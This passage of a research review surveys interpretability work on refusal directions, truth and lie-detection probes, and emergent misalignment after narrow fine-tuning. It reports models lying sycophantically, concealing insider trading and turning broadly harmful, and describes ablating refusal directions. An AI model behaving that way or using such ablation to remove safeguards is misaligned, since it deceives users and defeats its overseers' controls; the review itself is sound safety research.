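For difference-in-means, about a tenth of the connections were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 in each of three models. In the two models where the researchers compared all three vectors, the circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. When they steered with one vector but let its effect pass only through another vector's circuit, most of the effect remained. Random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1.

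These vectors differ in geometry but work through much the same circuit. However, the study covers only what happens after a vector is added, and the researchers added all three at the same layer. It doesn't show how many routes lead to that layer, or whether refusals without steering use the same circuit. Running the same circuit analysis on unsteered refusals with different causes would address both questions. If these refusals share a decision point, the circuits for dangerous and for unanswerable requests should differ in early layers and coincide in later ones. If they take parallel routes, the circuits should stay largely separate until close to the output, and swapping them should fail.

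Ablating directions in combination can't by itself show whether refusal has one mechanism or several. If two routes are each enough to produce refusal, the model still refuses when either one is ablated and stops when both are. But a single mechanism that sums two entries can behave the same way. The toy model, for example, refuses the request at (2, 2) until both entries are removed.

A more informative experiment would hold the proposed decision point, the component along the refusal direction, fixed while changing what leads to it. Researchers could add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, with and without resetting the refusal component to its original value at every later layer. If the reset makes the induced refusals disappear, harmfulness acts through the refusal direction, and if they persist, there is another route. The reverse experiment would ablate the harmfulness direction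 on harmful requests and restore only the refusal component, to see whether refusal returns. Repeating both experiments with directions for ignorance, ambiguity and conflicting instructions would show which reasons for refusal also act through the refusal direction.

Such a test needs a refusal direction that the model uses. One check is to replace the entire activation for a harmful request, at the relevant place, with the activation for a matched harmless request, since this transfers only what the model produces there. If changing one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, the extra effect may come from the method. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and checking whether the intervention still works. In the tiny network, this leaves only h₂, which is 0 in every run, so copying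 it from one run to another changes nothing.

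## Detecting and controlling: the case of truth

For openly harmful requests, one direction both separates harmful from harmless prompts and controls whether a model refuses. Researchers studying truth initially hoped to find a similar direction separating true from false statements. A probe could use it to detect when a model states something false, and adding it to the model's activations could make the model more truthful. Probes now detect truth across fairly varied material, but steering has been less successful. In one recent study, a direction that detected truth in every domain tested made a model's answers slightly worse when used for steering.

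### One truth direction, then two

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that a classifier trained on a model's activations could tell true statements from false ones on several topics. All their training statements were affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifier failed when they inserted the word "not" into statements. Marks and Tegmark showed that linear probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements worked on new topics, but it remained unclear why both kinds were necessary.

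Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, in affirmative and negated versions. They then approximated each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G, a general truth direction, points from false to true in both forms. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

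Going from false to true therefore changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its score changes by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the two vectors are equally long, the change is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

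In Llama-3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both forms with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. A classifier based on t_G was about 94% accurate on 104 replies from role-played scenarios in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. These results are all about detection, and Bürger and colleagues left the effects of intervening on the two directions to future work.

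The balance between the two vectors depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7 of 32, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G dominated. As the formula predicts, probes trained on simple affirmative facts ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in early layers and classified them well in middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

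### From simple statements to other tasks

Statements about cities are much simpler than most of what a model writes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets.

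The title of Azizian and colleagues' paper overstates how close to orthogonal the probes are. They call two probes near-orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which includes any angle above 60 degrees. In the 3,584-dimensional space of their main model, two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Their evidence that probes transfer poorly between tasks is stronger. A probe trained on six tasks did not match the seventh task's own probe, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six other tasks' probes.

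Six tasks may be too few. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate there but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where chance was 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task not in the training data. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and about ten examples per dataset were enough. But many of the wrong answers they used came from other answer options or from another language model, and these may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

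Some probes fail because the task is hard. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts, but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. On these counting statements, a probe trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on a two-city version, which a model can solve without counting, reached only 0.57. So the model's activations on the five-city statements contained a truth signal that the two-city probe missed. On statements with three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59 under one of the prompts, perhaps because the model had not worked out the answer. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the pattern.

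The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. But the question also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic transfer to simple facts. They transferred only weakly without it and reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

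### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the optimistic and pessimistic findings are compatible. A model may have some truth directions that work in nearly every domain, some that work in a few and some that work in only one. If a probe trained on one domain fails in another, it may have missed a general direction.

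To test this, they built seven datasets, five for basic kinds of truth and two for lying.

| Domain | Example or construction |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "99 < 100" |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly" |
| Ethical | Judging whether an action is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | Switching to the answer that the user prefers |
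| Expectation-inverted lying | Stating a truth after an instruction to play a dishonest person |

For the sycophantic set, the researchers first asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then asked each question again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured one answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. The honest examples had the same biography and question, but the user favoured the answer the model had already given.

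Probes trained on any of the five basic kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC on the two lying sets was only about 0.55. Probes trained on the lying sets also transferred poorly to the basic kinds, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them. But a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe.

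The probes' failure on sycophantic lying has two possible explanations. The model may have represented its answer as false in a way that the probes missed. Or its estimate of the truth may have changed in response to an apparent expert, in which case a truth probe should not flag the reply. The model switched more often when it was less confident in its original answer, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

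In the expectation-inverted set, a true statement counts as a lie because the model was told to be dishonest. A probe that tracked literal truth should therefore rank this set almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A score of about 0.55 suggests that the instruction also disturbed the signal for literal truth. The probe that works in all domains can't track literal truth alone, since it must classify true statements as honest in five sets and as lies in this one.

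That probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its success does not show that it transfers to new domains or that the domains share a common feature. A general detector can combine unrelated domain-specific ones. Suppose that truth in three domains affects three different entries of an activation. In each domain, the relevant entry is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the other two entries are 0. The probes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, and each is useless outside its own domain, but their sum, (1, 1, 1), separates true from false statements in all three.

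Chat training seems to have moved sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the basic kinds of truth other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Du and colleagues found that a base model's direction for factual truth still worked after post-training, so the change may mainly concern sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they show only that the two occur together.

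### Why some probes transfer

Plain cosine similarity gives every dimension of the activation space the same weight. In Llama-3.3-70B, activations have 8,192 entries, but the variation in this data is concentrated in about a hundred dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary and still give nearly identical scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

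cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The vectors w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the test activations, a table of how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. If every entry varied equally and independently, the formula would give the plain cosine between w_A and w_B.

A probe's score for an activation h is w·h, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Take activations with two independent entries whose variances are 100 and 1, and the probes w_A = (0.6, 0.8) and w_B = (0.6, −0.8). Their plain cosine is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (36 − 0.64)/(36 + 0.64) ≈ 0.97. The probes' scores are highly correlated because the second entry, where the probes differ, varies too little to affect most scores.

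Ying and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis cosine and the plain cosine with the AUROC for each pair of training and test domains. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56%. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between plain cosine and transfer, equivalent to an R² of 0.35. Part of the apparent separation between truth directions therefore comes from measuring it with the plain cosine.

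The high R² is less surprising given that the measure is a correlation between scores. A probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. Computing the measure requires labelled examples from the test domain to train that probe. The measure therefore helps explain why a probe transferred, but it can't be used to predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has examples.

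It also ignores differences that could matter for steering. In the example, adding w_A raises both entries, while adding w_B raises the first and lowers the second. If a later layer is sensitive to the second entry, the two additions could have opposite effects even though the probes almost always agree. Low variance in ordinary data limits how much an entry can contribute to detection, but the model may still respond strongly when someone changes that entry.

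### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues used a two-stage method called Stratified INLP to isolate directions that differ in generality. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) involves training a probe, removing the component along the probe's direction from every activation, and training a new probe on what remains. Each round gives a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

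In the first stage, they trained on all the domains together and obtained five general directions. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and up to 100% accurate on a test in which a simulated trader conceals insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time using what was left. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others.

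The poor transfer was expected because the second stage was designed to remove shared information, but enough information remained for accurate detection within a domain. On a smaller scale, Bürger and colleagues had also found that they could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both truth directions. Some of the remaining information may have little to do with truth, however. A language model wrote most of the statements for the five basic kinds, and its false statements may differ from its true ones in wording.

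Another experiment looked for truth directions shared by several domains but not all. The researchers used a method called LEACE to erase all linear information about truth in one domain, then trained new probes on the others. These probes remained accurate in their own domains and performed at chance in the erased one. In the remaining domains, some transferred well and others failed, depending on which domain the researchers had erased. This pattern fits a mix of directions, many of them partly shared in this way.

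### The reversal under steering

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B with 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark with checked answers, and paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question q, they measured

log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

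where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. An intervention helps if it increases this difference.

The difference rose by 0.05 on average with the domain-specific directions and fell by 0.07 with the general direction. The direction that best detected truth across domains therefore made the answers worse. Most of the domain-specific directions improved answers on SimpleQA, even though none of them came from that dataset and they had been chosen because they did not detect truth outside their own domains. This is modest transfer, because SimpleQA resembles several of the factual training sets.

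The effects are small. If the correct answer was originally four times as probable as the wrong one, an average domain-specific direction, with a change of 0.05 in natural logarithms, makes it about 4.2 times as probable. The general direction, with a change of −0.07, makes it about 3.7 times as probable. The effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence in correct answers it already favoured and rarely corrected an error.

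The researchers offer two explanations for the reversal. One is that SimpleQA measures factual knowledge, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one did, which supports this explanation. If this mismatch is the whole explanation, the general direction might still help when a user presses for a false answer.

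The other explanation is that the general direction is only a sum of domain-specific directions, which a probe can use but the model does not; the model uses the specific ones. This alone would explain a weaker benefit, but not harm. In the example with three domains, the unit vector along (1, 1, 1) has entries of about 0.58, so a push along it moves the relevant entry 58% as far as an equal push along that entry's own axis. The push does harm only if some part of the sum is harmful, and sycophancy is the obvious candidate. The second explanation therefore accounts for the results better when combined with the first.

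Neither has been tested thoroughly. The comparison uses one general direction in one model, and it applies all directions at the same strength rather than at strengths that produce equal side effects. Testing random directions of the same length would show how much of this small shift any disturbance of that size would cause. Still, the results give some support to the idea that the general direction acts differently, because the effective domain-specific directions mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer, while the general one raised the probability of both answers, and of the wrong one more.

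Other work adds to the evidence for a gap between detection and steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that truthfulness probes and steering work best with different directions within a model. They also transferred directions between models, using a linear map fitted to the two models' activations on neutral text. The translated probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, translated difference-in-means vectors kept less of their steering effect than the probes kept of their accuracy. However, nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

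### Truth directions during a conversation

A truth direction can also stop working within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma 3 27B's activations for correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the classifiers scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

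This might only mean that the classifier had learned which answer was expected. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to its training data, so that it had to identify the facts in both ordinary and opposite-day examples. They then replayed two conversations to the model, one about whether it was conscious and one in which an assistant made increasingly wild claims about chakras and finally called itself a god. At various points, they took a set of questions, subtracted the classifier's score for each incorrect answer from its score for the correct one, and added up the differences. The sum stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

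The model's answers also changed after the chakra conversation. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The classifier may therefore have been tracking what the model would now assert. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about their consciousness, the scores flipped depending on which side was speaking. Stories clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes of belief. Training the classifier on one kind of reversal had not made it reliable under another.

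The reversed steering effect after the chakra conversation involved a different direction, which the researchers extracted before the model answered and used to predict whether it would say yes. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the truth direction itself loses or reverses its causal role. The study covers only a handful of conversations, and the flips were clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter model.

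### Truth and refusal compared

One possible reason for the contrast with refusal is that truth depends on the content of an answer, whereas a model can refuse almost any request with the same few words. Adding one vector can make those words more likely in any context. To promote true answers, a vector would have to favour "Paris" after one question and "oxygen" after another, but it contains no information about which answer fits which question. It can help only if later layers combine it with the model's information about the question.

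Sadeghi and Becker found some evidence for this on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They steered models toward "unknown", using a direction taken from questions the models could not answer. Steering made a model decline to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where it gave varying wrong answers, but only 2–5 points more often where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering could change whether a model answered much more easily than it could change the answer itself. It rarely corrected an error, even when the model had produced the right answer in another attempt.

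*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in the small model Gemma 2 2B. A single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped data in formatting marks. A difference-in-means direction perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The formatting case is an easy one, however, because the researchers built that direction from the model's weights for the two competing opening tokens, so adding it favours one token over the other almost by construction. A direction built from activations was nearly perpendicular to it.

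Other findings don't fit a simple division between content and decisions. Choosing which of two conflicting instructions to follow is a decision about output, yet *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that the direction with the best separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, gave better control. This is the reverse of what Ying and colleagues found for general and specific truth directions. Harmfulness is a property of content, but Zhao and colleagues could change a model's judgement of it by adding or subtracting a direction.

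The evidence suggests that the difference between content and decisions explains why refusal is easier to steer than truth, but it does not establish this, mainly because researchers selected the two kinds of direction differently. Arditi and colleagues tried many candidates and kept the one that best controlled refusal, while Ying and colleagues chose truth directions for their accuracy as classifiers. Some of the difference in steering may come from these selection methods. A fair comparison would select truth directions by their effect on answers to separate validation questions, select refusal directions only by how well they detect refusal, and test both with side effects held equal. If refusal were still much easier to steer, the explanation would be more convincing.

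## Shared structure or similar data: the case of emergent misalignment

A direction from one dataset may work on another because the model represents a behaviour the same way in both. It may also work only because the datasets are similar in format, length or authorship, in which case it can fail if one of these changes. Emergent misalignment is a good case for testing which explanation is right, because researchers write the data that cause the behaviour and can change its features one at a time.

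### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley's team rated 20% of answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Later studies also produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

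Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that misaligned models give harmful answers to harmless questions, while their responses to harmful requests remain largely unaffected, so these models have not simply stopped refusing. Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only two of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs.

### Similar directions from different advice

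In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on different bad advice become misaligned in the same way. They fine-tuned copies of one chat model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for misalignment in each copy.

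According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at a single layer reduced it to 4%. Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data with different LoRA settings.

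This transfer of suppression is stronger evidence than similar geometry or a probe that works on both models. But the advice datasets have much in common besides being harmful. In each, a user asks for a recommendation and receives a bad one written by a language model. The fine-tuned models also share a starting point. The results show that different topics lead to a common direction under these conditions, but not whether the direction would survive a change of format. Soligo and colleagues caution that one effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation.

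### Changing the format

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made that change in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared models trained on advice with models trained on insecure code, and also rewrote existing datasets in another format while keeping the content. For example, they converted the medical data to code by putting the bad advice in a function that the user asks the model to write. They did the same with another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, which consists of unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

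The table shows the cosine similarity between the resulting misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | What differs | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | Content | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | Content and format | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | Content and format | 0.18 |
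| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Content | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | Format | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Content and format | −0.12 |

Dangerous medical advice and a liking for bad music have little in common, but their directions are more similar to each other than the directions from the same medical advice in two formats are.

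To estimate how much the Qwen directions could share, suppose each is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to all misaligned models, one specific to the format and one specific to the content. Let their squared lengths be g, f and c, with g + f + c = 1. The cosine between two directions is then the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share. The directions for medical advice and unpopular tastes differ only in content and have a cosine of 0.80, so g + f = 0.80 and c = 0.20. The directions for medical advice and its code version differ only in format and have a cosine of 0.46, so g + c = 0.46 and f = 0.54. That leaves g = 0.26, which should be the cosine when both content and format differ. The measured cosine was −0.12, so the data don't support even this modest common part.

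Noise could explain some of the low values. Models trained on the code versions were less misaligned, which may make their directions harder to estimate. Computing each direction twice from separate samples, as Joad and colleagues did for refusal, would show how reliable the estimates are.

Li and colleagues also tested transfer by ablation. The OLMo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

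Removing a direction that is nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction can still have a large effect on misalignment, because the effect also depends on how much of the removed direction the activation contains. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures misalignment, the second measures something unrelated, and the activation is (3, 20). The direction (−0.04, 0.999) is almost perpendicular to the first axis, but the activation has a component of about 19.9 along it. Removing that component raises the first entry from 3 to about 3.8. The first entry rises because the removed direction is slightly negative on that axis, and the rise is noticeable because the activation's second entry is large.

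The increase in misalignment was found with one pair of datasets in one model, without a random direction as a control. The result still contradicts the claim that a misalignment direction from any fine-tuned model will reduce misalignment in any other. It is less clear what the insecure-code direction represents. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models trained on insecure code give answers that are both more harmful and more code-like. A difference in means could pick up either property.

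Li and colleagues also found, on average across the models and datasets tested, 52.5% less misalignment with the code format than with the advice format. The evaluation questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code, so the result may depend as much on how closely the training data matches the test questions as on the training format itself.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of bad security advice and harmless data. The resulting models appeared aligned in the standard evaluation but gave misaligned answers when the prompt had a beginner framing. This is a reason to vary the test prompts too, since an evaluation in one format can miss misalignment that another would reveal.

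### Distance from the training data

If emergent misalignment spreads by similarity, prompts that resemble the training data should elicit more of it. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. They chose prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activation for each prompt and its average activation for the training prompts. They measured the distance between the two as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A language model then scored the harmfulness of each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100.

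Prompts farther from the training data elicited less harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 in the models without harmful fine-tuning. So the original model's activations contain information about where misalignment will appear after harmful fine-tuning.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. If they computed the correlations from these averages, as their description suggests, averaging had removed much of the variation between individual prompts. If that variation is independent, a correlation of about −0.22 across individual prompts would produce one of −0.72 across groups of 20. They also report the best layer for each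 model, although the pattern held across many layers.

The correlation with distance may also partly reflect how much freedom a prompt allows. An open-ended question leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence, and for the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data. Li and colleagues found no such strong relationship for insecure code, which makes this explanation less likely there.

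Zhang and colleagues found separate evidence that the original model matters. They used activations from before harmful fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards, and explained 20–50% of the variation. Unlike distance, their predictor did not use the training data, so some questions may be more likely to elicit misaligned answers whatever data the model was fine-tuned on. But the original model can't be the whole explanation, because models fine-tuned on different datasets were misaligned on different questions.

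Neither kind of evidence rules out a shared representation. Harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik often fail to trigger refusal, although the English refusal direction still works in those languages. Similarly, fine-tuning might connect a general misalignment mechanism to prompts near the training data and leave it mostly inactive elsewhere. Misalignment would then depend on a prompt's distance from that data, even though the mechanism was general.

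### A persona present before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for such a mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. Because the answer was identical, differences in the activations had to come from the descriptions. Nadaf repeated this in medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each domain kept the subspace spanned by the four directions that best captured the differences.

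Nadaf measured the overlap between subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 (4/5,120) for random subspaces. Even medicine and code, the least similar pair, had an overlap of 0.479. This is evidence of a representation that spans advice and code, although Li and colleagues found no common direction between those two formats.

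However, the system prompts describing reckless and cautious writers all used one sentence template, so part of the overlap may reflect that template. A contrast between writing styles, such as formal and casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. Nadaf acknowledges that a contrast can score highly because it looks the same in every domain. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so style alone does not explain the persona overlap.

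The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, and adding a random vector produced none. Because Nadaf had fixed the subspace before fine-tuning, fine-tuning cannot have created it.

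But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, and the success rate on that task fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf cannot tell whether the intervention removed misalignment in particular or the ability to take on a bad character at all. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The subspace therefore seems more important for acquiring the behaviour than for producing it later, though the later intervention may have been too weak.

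These tests also only partly address the gap between advice and code. Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8–5.2% of the time, less often than the controls trained on code presented as teaching material (4.5–8.0%). Because insecure code produced so little misalignment, the causal results mainly concern bad advice. They also don't show whether the subspace exists in the base model, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already gone through chat training.

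Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models given a system prompt with instructions to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75. With the evil prompt, the average correlation was only −0.08, but the models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in OLMo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

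The comparison shows that fine-tuning and prompting often spread harmful behaviour differently. Both could still use the same representation of a persona but activate it under different conditions, since an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, while fine-tuning teaches the model bad answers only to particular kinds of prompt.

### Shared attention heads

A shared direction could also come from different computations that happen to produce similar activations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) therefore looked for common components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

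The researchers computed a misalignment direction for each of the three fine-tuned models. They then inserted the output of each fine-tuned model's attention heads, one head at a time, into the original model and measured how far the activations moved toward that direction. Of the 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three models. If five heads were picked at random for each model, the three sets would almost never share even one head.

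To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
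| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads contribute to misalignment in all three models, though much less clearly in the medical one. They are also partly interchangeable between models. Using another fine-tuned model's outputs for the three shared heads restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers.

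This extends the evidence for shared structure from directions to the components that help produce them. But the tests used only nine prompts, and all three models started from the same model and were trained on advice in the same format. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Using the same text could make the directions, and therefore the rankings of heads, more similar. Repeating the search in a model trained on insecure code would show whether the shared heads are involved in misalignment generally or only in misaligned advice.

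### Varying format and source separately from content

Before calling a direction general, researchers should vary the format and source of the data separately from the content. If one language model wrote both a medical and a financial dataset as advice, comparing them tests only whether the direction works across content. Comparing medical advice with insecure code changes all three at once, so if the direction fails to transfer, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure. They can separate the effects of content, format and source by testing every combination of content and format, with data from at least two sources for each.

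*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), comes closest to this design. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same topic. Advice and tutoring transferred well to each other, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do.

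The result supports Li and colleagues' finding that the kind of exchange can matter more than its subject. However, Askin and colleagues measured behaviour, not whether directions transfer. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also generated the prompts for every combination of topic and task, so their grid separates the effects of topic and task from each other but not from the effect of a shared source.

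The source of the training data can affect the result even when the intended difference between datasets is clear. To avoid text written by language models, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from human answers to chemistry questions on a Stack Exchange site, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the upvoted ones caused some too. Without the upvoted set, all of the effect would have seemed to come from bad answers.

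Response length can similarly mislead researchers by making a model appear to have acquired a lasting property. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. After the safe training, the model seemed to resist becoming misaligned a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the resistance disappeared.

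Datasets for a broader test exist. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) assembles training sets from several research groups, on subjects including law, health, security, cars and careers, with secure code and educational insecure code as controls. Researchers could extract a direction from each set and ablate it in models trained on the others, which would show whether transfer depends on the content, format or source of the data.

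### Whether refusal passes the test

The standard refusal experiments vary the content of prompts much more than their source. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) follows Arditi and colleagues in taking harmful prompts from four collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and harmless ones from Alpaca. *Beyond a Single Direction* uses the same five sources, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses only AdvBench and Alpaca. In each case, the harmful and harmless prompts differ in who wrote them and why, as well as in harm.

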